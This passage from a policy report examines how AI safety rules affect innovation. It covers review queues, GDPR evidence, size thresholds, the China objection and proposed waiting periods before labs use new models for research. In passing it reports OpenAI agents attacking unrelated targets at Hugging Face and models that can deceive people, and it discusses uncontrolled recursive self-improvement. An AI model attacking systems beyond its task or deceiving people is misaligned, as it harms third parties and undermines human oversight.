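The length of the review can affect how often a lab releases models. The executive order of June 2026 asked for up to 30 days of government access, but an earlier outline asked for 90, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). For the lab in this example, a 90-day review would still be under way when the next model was ready. The lab could keep releasing six models a year only if a second team was free to start on the next one.

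The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), advised developers to consider whether their release plans should allow for the full 30 days. The public could wait longer, because the "trusted partners" get the model after those 30 days and may have it to themselves for a while.

### When reviewers become the bottleneck

This section has so far assumed that a reviewer is free whenever a model is ready. A team that needs 30 days for each model can review 12 in a 360-day year, and two labs that each submit six models a year fill that capacity. If a third lab also submits six, the team receives 18 models and reviews 12, leaving six waiting at the end of the year. The next model to arrive will wait 180 days before its review begins. Each lab also releases an average of four models that year instead of six, so the review reduces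 the labs' output as well as delaying it.

A queue can form even when the team has enough time on paper, because labs don't take turns. If models arrive at random, standard queueing theory gives the average wait before a review starts:

*average wait = T × u / (2 × (1 − u))*

If each safety review takes 30 days, the average wait before a review starts is 15 days when the review team is busy half the time and 135 days when it is busy 90% of the time. A review office therefore needs spare staff to keep waits short, and these may be hard to justify to whoever sets its budget.

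The US government has had trouble hiring cyber talent. Its Tech Force, a recruitment programme launched in December 2025, had brought in only ten employees by late May 2026, according to Defense One. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. Liu admits that an extra assessor takes time and money, but argues that both are manageable because these centres already have secure facilities, technical staff and government contracts. They could shorten the queue if they also took on some of the government's testing.

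A legal deadline would also help labs, since they could release a model if reviewers had not finished in time. But if the office had too few reviewers, it would let through models it had barely tested. The United States found a better solution for medicines. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that let the Food and Drug Administration hire more reviewers, and the agency aims to meet agreed review times. The median approval time for ordinary new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The drawback is that the agency depends partly on money from the companies it regulates.

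### What privacy rules did to startups

Economists have better data on the effects of other regulations than on the effects of AI rules. The most relevant example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018.

In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021), Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared the change in venture deals for European technology companies with the change for companies in the United States and elsewhere, and attributed the difference to the law. Their data began more than two years before the EU adopted the law in 2016 and ended almost a year after it took effect, according to INFORMS, the paper's publisher. European companies got fewer deals and less money. The effect was strongest for newer companies, companies that rely on data, and companies that sell to consumers.

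The size of the effect is less certain. ITIF's *Venture capital invested in EU technology firms has fallen* (2018) summarises the first version of the study. Jia and Wagman later wrote a separate report for the research institute DCI, and AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished in the Wake of GDPR* covers the published article. Jia, Jin and colleagues followed up with *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (2025), which uses data from 2014 to 2019.

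| Version | Estimated effect on European companies |
|---|---|
| First working paper, 2018 | 18% fewer deals; investment down by more than 50%, according to ITIF |
| Report for DCI | 26.1% fewer deals a month; 33.8% less money per deal |
| Journal article, 2021 | 36% less investment, according to AdExchanger |
| Follow-up, 2025 | 21% fewer deals led by American investors; 13% less money in those deals |

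The follow-up, NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment*, reports that deals by European investors did not fall significantly, and that American investors' pullback from Europe, worth about $1.6 billion a year, eased over time. Investors also moved towards companies closer to home. If some American money went to American startups instead, a comparison between the two regions would count it twice, once as a loss in Europe and once as a gain in the United States. The earlier estimates may therefore overstate how much investment the law eliminated by including some that only moved.

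The evidence on products is more worrying. Using data on 4.1 million apps in the Google Play Store from 2016 to 2019, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* that GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave and that the number of new apps fell by half. They used an economic model of the app market to estimate that the law reduces the value consumers get from apps by about a third in the long run.

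NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations* reports that the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%, almost as much as the number of new apps overall, which suggests that good apps disappeared along with bad ones. European apps did become less intrusive, but the study doesn't estimate the value of that privacy. Other changes in the Play Store during the same period could explain part of the result.

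For AI, these studies mainly support the concern that rules lead to fewer new companies. The GDPR covers almost any business that handles Europeans' personal data, however small. The closest match in AI is the EU's requirements for high-risk products, which will also cover small companies. SB 53 exempts nearly all startups, so there is little reason to expect a similar effect from it. Neither study measured how quickly researchers improved the underlying technology.

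### Size thresholds and the Porter hypothesis

Exemptions for small companies can cause a different problem, because a company may avoid growing to keep them. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), by Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen, examined this in France, where many labour rules start to apply when a company reaches 50 employees. It found that the share of companies filing patents dropped sharply just below that size. When demand for their products grew, companies just below the threshold also increased their patenting less than others did.

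The three economists calculated that the rules acted like a tax of about 2.5% on profit and reduced innovation across the French economy by a little over 5%. The loss was in minor improvements, not the most original inventions. The calculation depends on their model of the economy, but the drop just below 50 employees is visible in the data without the model.

This result is a concern for the EU AI Act, under which companies can lose concessions as they grow, but less so for SB 53. Few companies would turn down sales to stay under $500 million in revenue when compliance costs a tiny fraction of that. A lab might stay below SB 53's compute threshold, but it could do so by training more efficiently, which would not slow research.

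Some economists argue that regulation can encourage innovation. In 1995 Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde proposed that strict but flexible environmental rules push companies to find better ways of working, and that the savings can exceed the cost of compliance. Researchers divide this "Porter hypothesis" into a weak version, that regulation leads to some innovation, and a strong version, that regulated companies end up more competitive.

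*The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (2013), a review by Stefan Ambec and three colleagues, found fairly clear support for the weak version of the hypothesis and mixed evidence for the strong one. In 2018, Mark Cohen and Adeline Tubb combined the results of 103 publications on the strong version. The most common finding was no significant effect in either direction.

The weak version probably applies to AI safety. If a lab cannot release a model until its misuse filters work, it has a good reason to invent better filters. But this work may take researchers away from making the model more capable, so innovation in safety can increase while progress elsewhere slows. The strong version would also require the rules to make AI development cheaper or more productive, and nobody has shown that they do.

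The Porter research still gives one reason to prefer performance standards, which let labs choose their own methods and so compete to find the cheapest protection.

### Early evidence on AI rules

SB 53 and the EU AI Act are both recent, and no published study appears to have measured how either law has affected the speed of AI research or the number of new AI companies.

Research has not stopped under these laws. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. In November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times. This makes it unlikely that the laws have slowed the leading labs much. A small effect is still possible, because the labs might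 have moved even faster without them.

Privacy rules have delayed some AI products in Europe. Google made its chatbot Bard available in about 180 countries in May 2023 but did not launch it in the EU until July, after talks with privacy regulators. In June 2024, Meta postponed the EU launch of its AI assistant at the Irish privacy regulator's request, and it launched the assistant there in March 2025. These delays in product access are not evidence that the companies' research slowed.

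The clearest measurement of an AI restriction's effect comes from Italy, whose privacy regulator suddenly blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in the spring of 2023. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of programmers in Italy and other European countries on the software site GitHub. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, partly because the ban was easy to evade, and use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose. A safety test announced in advance and done before release would affect users quite differently, since nobody would yet depend on the model.

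The American review could provide better evidence, because officials and labs know when each review began and ended. But the White House has released little information about the process. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the review framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Even if the government published only the start and end dates of each review, with a few months' delay to protect trade secrets, researchers could calculate how long models waited and whether a queue was forming.

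### The China objection

Many opponents of safety rules argue that any delay helps China. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* recounts that this fear helped delay the June order. The objection is serious because a short lead can disappear quickly, but its strength depends on what the rule delays.

Suppose American labs release models six months ahead of Chinese ones. A 30-day review would cut that lead to five months. The lead would then stay at five months, because each model would be delayed by the same 30 days. The labs could also keep using their new models for their own research during the review, and the US government would already have access to them. Chinese developers would also wait longer for whatever they can learn from using American products.

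A limit on research is a bigger disadvantage in a race. Delays can add up, because a late start on one generation of models also delays the next. In Lifland's model, making labs wait 60 to 90 days before using each new AI model for AI research delays the full automation of that research by about two months. If Chinese labs kept their pace, a six-month American lead would shrink to about four months.

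A delay can also protect a lead if the time is spent on security. Anthropic planned to use its extra six weeks partly to secure the weights of its next model. A thief who stole those weights could wipe out a six-month lead. Six weeks is 23% of six months, so if preventing theft were the only benefit, the delay would have to reduce the chance of such a theft by more than 23 percentage points to be worthwhile.

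Amodei accepts much of the objection. He wrote in November that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and gives this as one reason not to pause development altogether. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei answers that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. He supports three bills for this purpose, including one on chip security.

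Lifland thinks this answer underestimates the problem. In his view, making the risks very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. An agreement with China would then be necessary, and he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious. If China refused, he would have American labs continue as slowly as they could without losing.

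The US and Chinese governments have at least started to talk. In a note to his November essay, Amodei welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is far from an agreement to slow AI development, which each side would also need a way to verify.

Competition within the United States may be as much of an obstacle to a slowdown as China. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said there was "zero chance" of a slowdown and added: "I’m not even talking China—Elon Musk would never slow down." Musk has since endorsed Amodei's September essay calling for a slowdown, though endorsing an essay is much easier than delaying a model.

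### When delay is the purpose

Some supporters of safety rules think AI is developing too fast and want rules that slow it. Others argue that safety rules cause no delay. Both arguments can be right about different rules, but they contradict each other when applied to the same rule, so a supporter of a bill should say which argument applies to it.

Employees of frontier labs who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July 2026 asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). The letter asks for a way to slow development if necessary, not for a slowdown now.

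Amodei went further in September, arguing that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers used the time well. He wrote that the slowdowns proposed in 2023 made little sense because models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers from them. He compared this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show such behaviour, he wrote, so researchers can learn from them.

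Amodei was also alarmed by the break-in at Hugging Face, in which a group of OpenAI agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task. He worried that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

His November plan includes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could lengthen. During that time, nobody could use a much more capable new model to improve future frontier models. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement or understanding.

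For example, suppose a lab finishes Model C on 1 March and has to wait 60 days before using it in its own research. The lab can sell Model C immediately if it meets any other requirements, but until 30 April its researchers have to use the older Model B when they work on Model D. The waiting period slows research without delaying sales, whereas a pre-release review mostly delays sales.

Regulators would have to prevent rival labs from buying access to Model C and using it for their own research during those 60 days. They would also need to define a "significantly" more capable model clearly, or a lab could avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps. Inspectors would probably need access to the lab's internal records, because outsiders can see little evidence of whether a lab is using a model for research.

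Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter version. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait at least 14 days before using that model for capability research. Lifland estimates how much each version would delay two milestones if labs followed it throughout the rapid phase of AI progress that he expects.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can automate nearly all office work |
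|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small. Lifland describes them as very uncertain, but they suggest that a waiting period would slow research much more than Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining.

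The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days has drawn criticism. The Straits Times describes it as a sign of the pressure on labs to balance safety with investors' demands. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment that Anthropic may extend. According to Constantin, Amodei also argues that six weeks is "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A lab that waits alone bears the full burden and gives its rivals a chance to catch up, so the shorter period doesn't show that Amodei's support for a longer compulsory one is insincere.

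The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is more critical of Amodei's approach. In September he compared it to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when the only safe choice was to stop. After the November essay, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He imagines six more generations of Claude following once self-improvement takes off, and calculates that even if each waited the full 14 days, the total delay would be only 12 weeks.

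A deliberate slowdown also harms people, because it postpones AI's benefits. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later, takes this harm seriously. Suppose AI would lead to treatments that save 100 lives a day, and a safety rule delays them by 75 days. The delay would lead to 7,500 deaths. If the rule is meant to prevent a disaster that would kill 100 million people, it would on average save more lives than are lost to the delay if it reduces the chance of that disaster by at least one in 13,000.

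That is a low threshold if a slowdown does make such a disaster less likely, but nobody knows how to measure an effect that small. People who think that a disaster is plausible and that researchers would use the time well will favour a long delay, while those who doubt either point will worry mainly about the patients who have to wait.
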